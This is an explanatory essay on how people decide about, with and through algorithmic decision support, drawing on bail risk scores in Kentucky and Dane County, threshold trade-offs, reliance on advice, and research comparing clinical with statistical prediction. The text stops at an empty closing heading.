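# How People Make Decisions About, With and Through Algorithmic Decision Support

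## What does it mean to decide about, with or through an algorithm?

Algorithmic decision support is any system that computes a prediction or recommendation from data for use in a decision. It may be a formula simple enough to work out on paper, a model fitted to thousands of past cases, or a language model that answers in prose. Judges consult such systems when setting bail, doctors when reading scans, child-protection staff when screening reports of abuse, and employers when sifting job applicants.

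Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, places these arrangements on a spectrum according to how much of the decision they leave to a person. At one end, a person decides with no algorithmic information. Further along, the person sees a prediction, or a prediction and a recommendation. At the far end, a rule based on the algorithm determines the outcome, and nobody decides the individual case.

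A prediction estimates what is true or what will happen, such as a 30% chance that a defendant will miss court. A recommendation proposes an action, such as releasing her without money bail. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable before a prediction can lead to a recommendation. That decision cannot be derived from the data, and the same predictions are compatible with many different recommendations.

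Kentucky introduced risk scores and recommendations at different times. From March 2011, court staff scored arrested people on a checklist of twelve questions, which McKay (2025) reproduces in *Who decides?*. For example, a pending case added seven points, the lack of a verified and settled local address two, and a prior felony conviction one. Totals of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14–24 as high, and an officer could tell the judge the level over the phone. In June 2011, a state law added a recommendation against money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. Albright estimates that the recommendation by itself raised release without money bail by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off. She attributes this to judges carrying less of the blame if they follow a recommendation and the defendant then offends or fails to appear. Her explanation may not be complete, but the scoring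 had not changed, so the judges were responding to something more than information about risk.

### Three relations to a system

People decide *about* an algorithm when they choose whether to build, buy, consult or keep it. They decide *with* it when they weigh its output when deciding a particular case. They decide *through* it when they set its target, data, threshold or instructions and it then acts on cases.

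One person can decide in more than one of these ways. Until June 2011 a Kentucky judge could leave the risk level out of the phone call, so in each case the judge made a small decision about the system before making any decision with it. Albright estimates that the levels played a part in about 80% of cases in that period. After the new law made the risk level a compulsory part of the call, the judge still decided how much weight to give it.

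The line between deciding with an algorithm and deciding through one can blur. The legislators who recommended lenient bail for every score below 14 never met the defendants, and because judges could override the recommendation, it affected a defendant only to the extent that the judge followed it. In 2013, Kentucky began to phase in a programme that automatically released low-risk people on certain minor charges, with no judge involved. Whoever wrote the eligibility criteria had in effect decided those cases in advance. This is delegation, which means handing a decision to a system that carries it out without a person deciding each case. In *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (2025), Albright found that the programme cut the hours that eligible people spent in detention by 43% and raised missed court dates by 3.3 percentage points. According to Kentucky Pretrial Services, its staff may still release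 people who meet set criteria without contacting a judge, and judges decide the rest.

In *Doing AI*, Meyer (2024) instead divides the topic into three questions an organisation has to settle: for which decisions it will use an algorithm, by which process it will produce the output, and how it will use the results. The first is close to deciding about a system. The second includes the choices of data and method that people make when building one, which are a large part of deciding through it. The third fits less neatly because Meyer includes two quite different arrangements under it. The output may trigger an action automatically, perhaps with a supervisor who steps in when something abnormal happens, or it may inform a person who then decides.

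Meyer's questions cover the stages of an organisation's project, and he stresses that they overlap, since a plan for using the output is already part of the case for building the system. The three relations instead describe what a person is considering, which is a system when she decides about an algorithm, a case when she decides with one, and a rule for cases she will never see when she decides through one. This makes them more useful for sorting evidence about behaviour, because an experiment on whether people will choose an algorithm over their own judgement is weak evidence of how they will treat its advice once they have it.

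Meyer adds that a person deciding with a system can contribute only if she has information besides its output. He asks what to make of a bank employee who approves loans based on a score and knows nothing else about the applicants. Formally, she decides, but it is hard to see what she adds. The people who set the score's threshold seem much more like the ones who made the decision. This is a problem for laws that require a person's involvement.

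### Who decides what in a bail case

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a risk score that courts in many parts of the United States use at the first hearing after an arrest. Four states have adopted it statewide. The judge at that hearing decides whether the defendant goes home before trial and on what conditions. By then, several other people have made choices that affect the case.

| Step | Who decides | Relation to the score |
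|---|---|---|
| Adopt the score, keep it or drop it | State or local court system | About |
| Choose outcomes, factors and points | The score's developers | Through |
| Match scores to conditions of release | A local team of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and others | Through |
| Work out one defendant's scores | Court staff, following fixed rules | None: they look up records and add points |
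| Release or detain, and on what conditions | The judge | With |

The "through" entries need the qualification made above: where a judge has the last word, these people shape the decision without settling it.

The score draws on nine factors, including age, pending charges, past convictions and past failures to appear. Staff convert the points into two scales from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and into a yes-or-no flag for violence, according to *How the PSA Works* from APPR, the initiative that helps courts put the score into practice. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* states that the score itself recommends neither release nor detention. A local grid then matches the results to release conditions. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves detention out of the grid and calls its entries "presumptive" conditions, a starting point for the judge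 and not a recommendation.

Local practice does not always follow this. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* has "Release Recommendations" in its heading, and moves a defendant up one risk level if the violence flag is present. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) studied Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge receives an overall recommendation along with the scores and may accept, modify or ignore it. Calling a printed recommendation a presumption probably makes little difference to the judge who reads it.

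The Dane County judge does meet Meyer's condition. She has a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Sometimes the defence lawyer tells her how long the defendant has lived and worked in the area, and the prosecutor may add details of the arrest. None of this is among the factors behind the score, so it is private information, meaning relevant facts that the person has and the algorithm does not.

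### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A threshold is the point on a score at which the recommended action changes. Suppose that 20 of 100 defendants would miss a hearing if released. (In Dane County, defendants missed court in 29.4% of 1,891 cases.) At a given threshold, the score flags 30 people as high risk, 12 of whom would miss a hearing. Those 12 are hits. The 8 people who would miss a hearing but are not flagged are misses, and the 18 who are flagged but would appear are false alarms. The remaining 62 are correctly unflagged.

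The score is correct for 74 people out of 100. A score that flagged nobody would be correct for 80, but it would find none of the people the court is worried about. The number of correct answers is therefore a poor way to judge a score whenever wrongly flagging someone and missing someone matter to different degrees.

The court can reduce either error by moving the threshold, but this increases the other. The three rows below apply different thresholds to the same scores for the same defendants, and all the figures are invented.

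| Threshold | Flagged | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 6 | 14 | 4 |
| Middle | 30 | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Low | 50 | 16 | 4 | 34 |

The best row depends on *k*, the ratio of the harm of a miss to the harm of a false alarm. The total harm is 14*k* + 4 at the high threshold, 8*k* + 18 at the middle one and 4*k* + 34 at the low one. The middle threshold does the least harm if *k* is between about 2.3 and 4. The court should flag fewer people if *k* is below that range and more if it is above. The value of *k* can't be worked out from the scores. A more accurate score would allow fewer misses for the same number of false alarms, but unless it were perfect, someone would still have to decide how to weigh one against the other.

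Real thresholds contain the same judgement, usually implicitly. About 90% of Kentucky's cases scored below the cut-off of 14 and so received the lenient recommendation, although judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that matching the judges' existing practice would have meant recommending leniency only for scores below 4. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues concluded from preliminary data that the recommendations might be too severe unless the cost of a new crime is high enough, which is a claim about *k*.

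### What counts as being right

Calling a judgement a hit or a miss assumes a ground truth, the outcome or expert standard against which the judgement is scored. For the PSA, a failure to appear means that a person missed a hearing and the court responded with a warrant or something similar, so an absence that the judge lets pass does not count. Similarly, a "new criminal arrest" excludes offences that never lead to an arrest.

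A deeper problem is that the decision itself can hide the outcome. If the court detained all 30 flagged defendants, it would in time learn of the 8 misses among the 70 it released, but it would learn nothing about the 18 false alarms, because people in jail can't show that they would have come back. Researchers call this problem selective labels. McKay points out that it also gives the judge a lopsided incentive, because a mistaken release may become public but nobody can identify a mistaken detention.

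Recommendations are harder to evaluate than predictions because a recommendation can be bad even when the prediction behind it is accurate. Releasing a defendant with a reminder may be better than detaining them, even if they were correctly predicted to miss court. APPR reports research in which reminders improved appearance rates by roughly 30 to 50%. Experiments mostly avoid having to evaluate recommendations by asking participants for a prediction or a classification with a known answer.

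### Override, over-reliance and under-reliance

A person overrides an algorithm when their final decision departs from its recommendation. In Kentucky, a judge could do this by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the officer on the phone. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Since an override can either correct the algorithm's error or reject correct advice, the override rate alone doesn't measure how often people were right to override.

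The two failures trade off much as misses and false alarms do. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants who saw only its overall advice followed it in 67.8% of trials where it was right and overrode it in 43.8% of trials where it was wrong. Participants who also saw explanations and separate advice for each kind of input followed right advice more often (77.4%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%). They were no better at telling good advice from bad, but they followed more of it. Because three quarters of the advice was right, this raised the share of appropriate responses from 61.8% to 66.9%.

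A judge can agree with an algorithm without being influenced by it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites judges who followed the PSA's recommendations 70% of the time, but they would surely have made some of the same decisions without it. The overlap between what the algorithm recommends and what a judge would do anyway can be large. In Dane County, the judge released defendants on a signature, with no money down, in 705 of the 948 cases where the printout was available and in 705 of the 943 where it was not.

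To tell whether advice influenced a single decision, a researcher needs to know what the person thought beforehand. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that they disagree on whether this matters. Ten compare only the advice with the final decision. This method counts participants as over-reliant if they were already wrong, saw wrong advice and stayed wrong, though the advice may have changed nothing. Another ten also use the person's first judgement and look at cases where it differs from the advice. They can then see whether people who started out right switched to wrong advice, and whether people who started out wrong switched to right advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance can't be inferred when the first judgement and the advice agree. The stricter method measures influence better, but it discards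 every case of agreement and works only if the experimenter asks for a first judgement.

### Judging before or after seeing the advice

Asking people for a judgement before showing them advice changes the task. In the usual laboratory procedure, the judge–advisor system, participants answer, see the advice, and then give a final answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) follows this procedure and asks for a confidence rating with each answer. Researchers can instead show the advice from the start, but *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites evidence of anchoring, in which people stick more closely to a recommendation they see at the outset than to one they see after forming a provisional view.

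Another option is to withhold the advice from the person altogether. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) collected a human judgement and an AI judgement independently, and brought in a second human to break the tie when the two differed. In every dataset they examined, this did better than showing people the advice, though it requires a second person for each disagreement.

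Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a first judgement before showing the advice, and 20 used lay participants. Bail decisions are made by judges, and the procedures in Kentucky and Dane County had no step at which the judge committed to a first view. The Kentucky officer gave the judge the facts and the risk level in one phone call, and the Dane County judge had the printout available for the hearing itself. If anchoring works in court as it does in the laboratory, experiments that ask for a first judgement will tend to understate how closely judges follow a score. Measuring a score's influence in court means comparing groups of cases, as Imai and colleagues did in Dane County, where staff gave the judge the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit.

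## How have researchers framed human judgement and automated support?

In Dane County, Imai and colleagues studied how a printout affects a judge's decisions, whereas the psychologists who first compared people with formulas treated the two as rivals and asked which predicted better. Engineers, management scientists, economists and scholars of public administration have since studied similar situations, and each group defines success differently. As a result, a clinician can count as an expert in one literature and a poor performer in another, even if both are factually correct.

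### People against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a review of about 20 studies that compared how well people, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical models forecast outcomes such as academic success and violence (Kahneman and Klein, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, 2009). In a typical study, a clinician reads a file and makes a forecast, a formula makes another from some of the facts in the file, and the researcher later checks both against what happened. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case. Meehl thought this was partly because clinicians neglected base rates, meaning how common an outcome is in the group a patient belongs to.

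By this demanding standard, even a professional who far outperforms novices could have done better if a weighted sum of a few variables predicts new cases more accurately than she does from the same information.

In this design, the clinician and the formula work separately, so the result doesn't show what the clinician would do if she had the formula's answer as advice. The design also depends on someone being able to build a formula. Kahneman and Klein accept that this requires confidence in the list of variables, an outcome that can be measured reliably, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the expense, and conditions that are unlikely to change and make the formula obsolete. Bail decisions meet these requirements unevenly, because courts have plenty of similar cases but selective labels leave gaps in the outcome data.

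### The dispute over expert intuition

Daniel Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After the tests and interviews, he felt strongly that he knew each candidate, but figures from the training school indicated that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He named this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

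His later work with Amos Tversky started the research programme known as heuristics and biases. A heuristic is a mental shortcut. In 1969, in their first study, they asked experienced methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many cases they would choose for various experiments. The experts knew the relevant rules but chose badly when they followed intuition. Typical studies in this programme use questions for which the researcher knows the right answer, or knows that some detail should make no difference. For example, people who first consider whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 give much higher estimates than people who first consider $30,000. This effect, called anchoring, may also pull a judge towards a recommendation she hears early.

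In 1986 Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how fire commanders choose a course of action when they have no time to compare many options. The commanders usually thought of only one option, not the two the researchers had expected them to compare. They imagined carrying it out, and modified or replaced it if they foresaw a problem. Klein's explanation was that they had learned patterns over years of experience, so a workable option came to mind first.

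This became a model for naturalistic decision making, a programme that studies experienced people at work. Its researchers often interview experts about specific incidents to find out which cues they use. In one such study, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but they couldn't at first explain how. When interviewed, they described a range of cues, some of them not yet in the medical literature, and the researchers later used this work to train new nurses. Researchers in the programme also recognise that experts make mistakes. It took shape at a meeting in 1989, a year after the crew of the USS Vincennes, one of the US Navy's most technologically advanced ships, mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner.

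The two schools disagree partly because they judge expertise by different standards. Naturalistic researchers usually rely on peers to identify experts, then compare other practitioners with the best ones. Heuristics-and-biases researchers prefer to compare a professional with a model that makes the best possible use of the available information. A clinician whom peers consider an expert can easily do worse than such a model. However, peers may admire a colleague who is confident but wrong, and comparing forecasts leaves out other things experts do, such as noticing that a case is unusual or thinking of an option.

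Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to work out when people should trust professional intuition, and agreed on more than they had expected. Both accept Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation brings stored information to mind, and that information supplies the answer. Intuition can therefore be trusted only if the environment contains valid cues, meaning things a person can identify that have a stable relationship to what happens next, and the person has had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. They think medicine and firefighting offer fairly valid cues, whereas the future price of a single share is close to unpredictable.

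They also agreed that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy and that skill is usually uneven. An auditor may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. They expect algorithms to do much better than people in two situations. One is where cues are weak, because people overlook weak regularities or apply them inconsistently. The other is where events are so predictable that lapses of attention are the main source of error, as with automatic trains at airports. They add that an algorithm that replaces human judgement still needs human supervision, which is hard to maintain because people become less vigilant once the algorithm is in charge.

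Kahneman and Klein continued to disagree about how often intuition goes wrong and how to interpret resistance to formal methods. When staff object to an algorithm, Kahneman tends to see an obstacle to overcome, while Klein tends to see a reason to doubt the method.

Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that the two conditions were not new. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions. The two conditions are hard to apply, however. Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible, partly on the evidence that experts consistently failed to beat newspaper readers at it. If experts' failure is the evidence that an environment is unpredictable, the claim that experts fail in unpredictable environments risks becoming circular. An algorithm can provide a partial check.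 If it predicts new cases well, the data must contain valid cues, but poor predictions don't establish that the environment is unpredictable, because the useful cues may be missing from the data.

Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that listed court judges among the professionals whose experience had not led to good performance. Judges do many kinds of work and might be good at some of it. But they seem to have little opportunity to learn to predict who will miss court, whatever cues are available, because a bail judge gets no feedback on whether the people she detains would have appeared.

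### Operators and automation

Human-factors researchers study how people work with equipment. Much of their work on automation starts with a situation, in a plant or cockpit, where a machine already does most of the job and a person supervises it. The arrangement succeeds if the person and machine together perform safely and well, including on the rare occasions when the machine fails.

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial process control. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer can't work out how to automate. Operators then have to monitor the system and take over when something goes wrong. Their skills fade without practice, but they need more skill than usual when they take over because the process is probably behaving strangely.

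Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person can't reliably monitor a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She also argues that if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is in no position to judge which of those decisions to accept. She calls this "an impossible task". She adds that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

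Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, supported by a few studies and the occasional anecdote. In one study close to decision support, Ephrath found in 1980 that performance was worse with a computer aid, because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. Bainbridge's point about fading skill applies less directly to bail, since a judge who is given a score still decides every case.

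Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced four terms that researchers still use. "Use" is voluntarily switching automation on or off. "Misuse" is relying on it too much, though the term doesn't imply bad intent. "Disuse" is neglecting it or using it too little. "Abuse" is designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, which leaves the operator with whatever tasks remain. Bainbridge had made much the same complaint about designers.

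*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives real examples of operators relying too much and too little on automation. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse on false alarms, which are hard to avoid when the thing to detect is rare. Suppose a system makes 10,000 checks and only 10 involve a real fault. If the alarm catches all 10 and sounds wrongly in just 1% of the other checks, it produces about 100 false alarms, so roughly ten out of every eleven alarms are false. An operator who starts ignoring the alarm will be right most of the time but will miss the real faults. The remedy may be a different alarm threshold, which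 the designer chooses. The category of abuse matters because investigators who blame only an inattentive operator may have overlooked a problem with the design.

These terms only partly overlap with over-reliance and under-reliance. A judge who never opens a risk printout neglects the system whether or not its advice is correct, but she under-relies on it only when the advice is correct.

### Levels of automation

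Designers also need to decide how much to automate. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a framework for this decision in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It builds on a ten-point scale that Sheridan had developed with Verplank. At the lowest level, the person does everything, and at the highest, the computer acts without regard to the person. In between, the computer may offer several options, suggest one, act if the person approves, or act unless the person vetoes it in time.

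They apply this range separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Having four dimensions, rather than the one in Albright's spectrum of bail arrangements, helps to describe mixed cases. With the Public Safety Assessment, for instance, fixed rules do the analysis, but the judge keeps control of the action. Kentucky's automatic release programme took the judge out of the choice as well.

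Parasuraman and colleagues propose comparing designs first by their effects on the person's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors. It is doubtful that anyone can predict the effects on the person from a design's level on the scale. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want researchers to spend less time on constrained, artificial situations and more on the problems of real operating environments. The scale can still be a good way to describe which tasks the person and the automation each do, even if it is a poor way to predict the effects of that division.

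*The ironies of human factors* (2025) raises a more general objection, criticising the discipline for treating variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control. It argues that few of the usual remedies, such as procedures and automation, would work unless people could adapt. On this view, an operator who departs from the procedure may be keeping the system running.

### Whether the system is worth having

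Management researchers have been more interested in whether a system improves an organisation's decisions enough to pay for itself. Meyer recounts that operations research, which applies mathematical methods to management problems, inspired great optimism in the 1960s. Some hoped that it would replace human decision-makers along with their limitations. In the 1980s the field fell into crisis as practitioners lost interest in these methods.

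In Nesta's *Human vs Machine*, Thea Snow, who then worked at the British innovation foundation, retells a similar story from one of Klein's books. The US military spent millions of dollars in the 1970s and 1980s on decision tools for commanders, then abandoned them because the commanders weren't using them. However accurate the tools were, they could not have improved decisions that commanders made without them.

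Meyer draws a similar distinction between accuracy and value. Computer scientists usually score a system by how well its output matches the ground truth. An organisation also needs to know how much the system improves its decisions and how much that improvement matters. Few studies follow a system after its introduction and compare its costs with its benefits, which would be the obvious way to find out. Meyer cites a review that found 1,836 papers from 2010 to 2021 on computerised decision support in hospitals, only 9 of which dealt with implementation costs.

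For deciding whether to automate a task, Meyer suggests four rules that Price proposed in 1985. They concern what the law requires, who does the task best, what each option costs, and what the people involved need in order to work with the system or accept it. These rules can conflict. An algorithm can process thousands of credit applications in an hour, while a careful employee needs several minutes for each one, so a bank that wants a person to consider every application has to accept a much slower service. Judging a system by its value to the organisation has a weakness here, because the bank's accounts will include the cost of the delay but not the value of a fairer hearing to an applicant.

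### Advice, settings and learned models

Behavioural decision researchers narrow the problem to how one person combines her own view with someone else's. In advice-taking experiments, they usually follow the judge–advisor procedure and measure how far participants move towards the advice. Some keep the advice the same and change only whether they attribute it to a person or an algorithm. Researchers normally compare the weight participants give the advice with the weight that would make their final answers most accurate. Meyer reports that people often give decision aids too little weight and sometimes too much. A bad enough weighting can be worse than following the aid completely or ignoring it.

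These experiments are useful because the researcher controls the conditions, knows how good the advice is and can work out what the participant should do with it, which is rarely possible in a courtroom. Their weakness is that the participant usually has no boss or colleagues, and no defendant in front of her.

Many researchers in human-computer interaction draw on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who argued in the 1980s that people depart from their plans as they respond to the particulars of a situation. In conversation, people use shared assumptions about the world to notice and repair misunderstandings. A computer doesn't share those assumptions, so designers have to supply some of the context. Wilson, Natali and colleagues apply this idea to medicine in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*. They count a tool as successful if clinicians make better decisions with it in realistic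 working conditions, and they found comparatively few prospective studies in such settings.

Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of about 2,200 papers on machine learning for covid-19, which identified no model with potential clinical use. This supports their case less than it may appear to, because the reviewers blamed methodological flaws and biases in the models, which watching doctors use them would not have fixed. Studies in real settings are also limited if they have no comparison group, because it is then hard to tell what the doctors would have done without the model.

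In machine learning, researchers typically test a model on cases it was not trained on and score its answers against the ground truth. Such a test may not involve a user. Some researchers include a person by designing systems that answer the cases they are likely to get right and pass the rest to that person. They judge the system by the combined results of model and person, sometimes subtracting a penalty for using the person's time. This approach requires estimating how well the person would do on each kind of case. Bainbridge argues that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. If so, a doctor's past record on a full mix of scans may be a poor guide to how she will do when she sees only the ones the model passed on.

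### Incentives and discretion

Economists also consider the decision-maker's interests. A judge may have private information, and she may also care about things that the public would not want to affect her decision. Either can lead her to override the algorithm's recommendation. Economists often work with administrative records and look for a rule change that affects only some cases, as Albright did in Kentucky. They usually evaluate decisions by the total harm from the resulting errors, including errors that nobody can trace to the judge.

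A recommendation may change what a judge believes or what she stands to lose. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models the second possibility, in which a mistake may feel worse, or bring more trouble, if the person made it by going against the recommendation. Meyer describes a similar problem for someone who supervises a system that is nearly always right. If she overrides it and causes a failure, she will probably suffer for it, but she may also be blamed for following it when it is wrong.

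Economic models explain less about how a judge forms her beliefs, and they need someone to specify the relative harm of each kind of error. Scholars of public administration are more likely to study the choice of goals itself. They examine how officials apply general rules to particular people, and how much discretion, or room for judgement, the rules leave. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), an early source for this approach, Simon argued that a person alone can't come close to full rationality because there are too many alternatives and too much information to consider, so she has to settle for an option that is good enough.

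Snow uses an invented social worker called Molly, who answers calls about children's welfare, to illustrate how people override an algorithm's ratings. Staff who do this work in London told Snow that their employers expect them to process 10 to 15 cases a day. In one example, the algorithm gives a child a low risk rating, but Molly phones the mother, thinks she may be having a psychotic episode, and escalates the case. In another, Molly escalates a low-rated case because a colleague told her that morning about a child who had died after similar reports. Snow approves of the first decision and treats the second as bias, although the agency's records would show both as overrides of a low rating.

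Sociologists of work look at what a system does to a worker's skill, status and responsibility. Bainbridge shared some of these concerns. She noticed that workers whose jobs had shrunk to monitoring would insist on high pay as the last symbol of the status they had lost. She also knew of a plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless the managers were there. Meyer takes up Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a person who stays in the process and absorbs the blame when the system fails. Interviews and observation are good ways to study these effects. They can show why a social worker rejected the score a system gave a child, but not whether the child was in danger.

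### One override, described ten ways

Suppose a defendant in Kentucky scores 10 on the 2011 checklist. This counts as moderate risk, so the law recommends release without money bail. The judge says "flight risk" to the officer on the phone and sets money bail anyway.

| Researchers in | Might describe it as | And would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical and statistical prediction | A human forecast replacing a formula's | Which forecast is right more often in such cases |
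| Heuristics and biases | A possible error caused by a vivid detail or a recent case | Whether irrelevant details change her decisions |
| Naturalistic decision making | Possible recognition of a pattern | Which cues she noticed, and how she learned them |
| Human factors | An operator rejecting a suggestion | How the call presented it, and how busy she was |
| Management decision support | Advice that the court paid for and did not follow | Whether the system improves decisions enough to justify its cost |
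| Advice-taking | Low weight on advice | What she thought before she heard the recommendation |
| Human-computer interaction | A response to something in the situation that the score leaves out | What happened during the call |
| Machine learning | A case that the system might have passed to her without a recommendation | Whether she does better than the model on cases like it |
| Economics | Use of private information, or protection against blame | Whether she overrides less when she would carry less of the blame |
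| Public administration | An exercise of discretion | Her reasons, and whether she treats similar defendants alike |

Many of these descriptions can be true at once. The judge may have given the advice little weight because of something the officer mentioned in a hurried call, and the system may also not be worth its cost in that court. Knowing how the recommendation was presented in the call wouldn't show whether her forecast was accurate.

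The descriptions from heuristics and biases, naturalistic decision making and economics compete more directly, because they explain the same two words differently. The judge may have been thinking of last week's case, have recognised a real sign that the defendant would flee, or have wanted to avoid criticism. More than one of these could have played a part, but they lead to different predictions. A skilled judge's overrides should pick out defendants who are more likely to miss court. A judge who is worried about blame should override less when a rule gives her cover, even if she learns nothing new about the defendants. The response that Albright found to Kentucky's June 2011 law fits the second prediction, and suggests that recognition can't fully explain how judges had been setting bail.

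It is harder to establish whether this override was a mistake, because a defendant who can't pay stays in jail and researchers can't observe what the defendant would have done if released. They can check the judge's forecasts more easily when she releases someone for whom the system recommended stricter conditions, but those cases may be quite different.

The description from public administration raises a disagreement that better outcome data would not resolve. A judge might expect a defendant with a high risk score to miss a hearing but release him anyway, because in jail he would lose his job and his children would be left without support. If he does miss the hearing, a researcher comparing forecasts would record an error, even though the judge predicted correctly and decided that the job and the children mattered more.

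## Do algorithms predict better than the people they advise?

Researchers who compare forecasts measure only how often a judge was right about what would happen, and ignore what she wanted to achieve. By this measure, formulas did better than people overall in the 20 or so studies that Meehl reviewed in 1954, and later reviews have mostly found the same.

*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) drew on nearly 100 comparisons from the social sciences, and in almost all of them the formula did at least as well as the professionals. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than professionals on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33–47% of studies and the professionals in 6–16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

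In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl had already summed up these 136 studies by calling formulas almost invariably "equal to or superior to" human judgement. That is fair, but the wording makes it easy to miss how many of the comparisons were ties. When the two tie, the formula is still preferable if it costs less than a professional's time.

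Later reviews of particular fields found similar or larger gaps. Aegisdottir and colleagues (2006) pooled 67 studies of mental health predictions and found that formulas had a 13% advantage in the most rigorous group of studies. Kuncel and colleagues (2013) reviewed hiring and admissions and found that using a formula to combine the information improved predictions of job performance by more than 50%.

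### Why simple formulas do well

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argues that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining the information. He cites a study by Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated the overall severity. The severity ratings were essentially unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

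People combine information badly partly because they are inconsistent. Suppose that 100 out of 200 defendants have missed a hearing before, and that 70 of these would miss the next one, compared with 20 of the other 100. If we know only whether each defendant has missed a hearing before, the best rule is to predict a missed hearing for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. This rule is right in 70 + 80 = 150 cases, or 75%.

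Suppose a judge knows this rule but, because she is tired or distracted, gives the opposite answer in a random fifth of the 200 cases. She is right in 75% of the 160 cases where she follows the rule and 25% of the 40 where she doesn't, which makes 120 + 10 = 130 correct answers, or 65%. That is ten percentage points below the rule's accuracy, even though she believes nothing false about defendants.

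A formula that always gives an expert's usual answer can do better than the expert. In a method called bootstrapping, researchers fit a formula to an expert's past judgements and use it in place of the expert. In a study by Goldberg, this did better than 26 of 29 clinical psychologists at judging whether patients were neurotic or psychotic.

Dawes and Corrigan tested whether the formula captures the expert's wisdom and removes the lapses. For each of several studies, they put the cues on a common scale and generated 10,000 sets of weights, each with random sizes but the right signs. The figures below are correlations with the true outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The last column shows how weights fitted to outcomes did on new cases.

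| Prediction | Judges | Formula copied from judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

Formulas with random weights predicted about as well as formulas with the judges' own weights, or better. This suggests that the judges mostly contributed the direction of each cue, meaning whether it raised or lowered the prediction.

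Dawes calls a linear model "improper" if its weights are not chosen to fit the outcome. Such models do well because the exact weights matter little. If two cues are unrelated, a score that counts the first double and a score that counts the second double still correlate at .80. Fitted weights also pick up chance patterns in the sample. Dawes says a researcher needs perhaps 15 or 20 cases per cue before fitted weights predict better than equal ones. Equal weights predicted better in the grade studies, which had 90 students and 10 cues, while fitted weights predicted much better in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 cues.

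Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. The judges' figure for faculty ratings comes from only 23 students, all of whom the admissions committee had accepted. The selective-labels problem applies here too, because applicants whom the committee rated poorly never received faculty ratings, so its judgement had less chance to show any correlation.

Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and found an apparent exception to bootstrapping. The officers were right about 74% of the firms on average, slightly better than the formulas derived from their judgments. When Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling the skewed financial ratios, the formulas beat most of the officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

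A formula can predict better than experts and still predict poorly. When a dean learned that a formula's predictions correlated .4 with later faculty ratings, compared with .2 for the admissions committee's, he replied, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that the dean was assuming someone could predict the rest of the variation in ratings.

### When to depart from the formula

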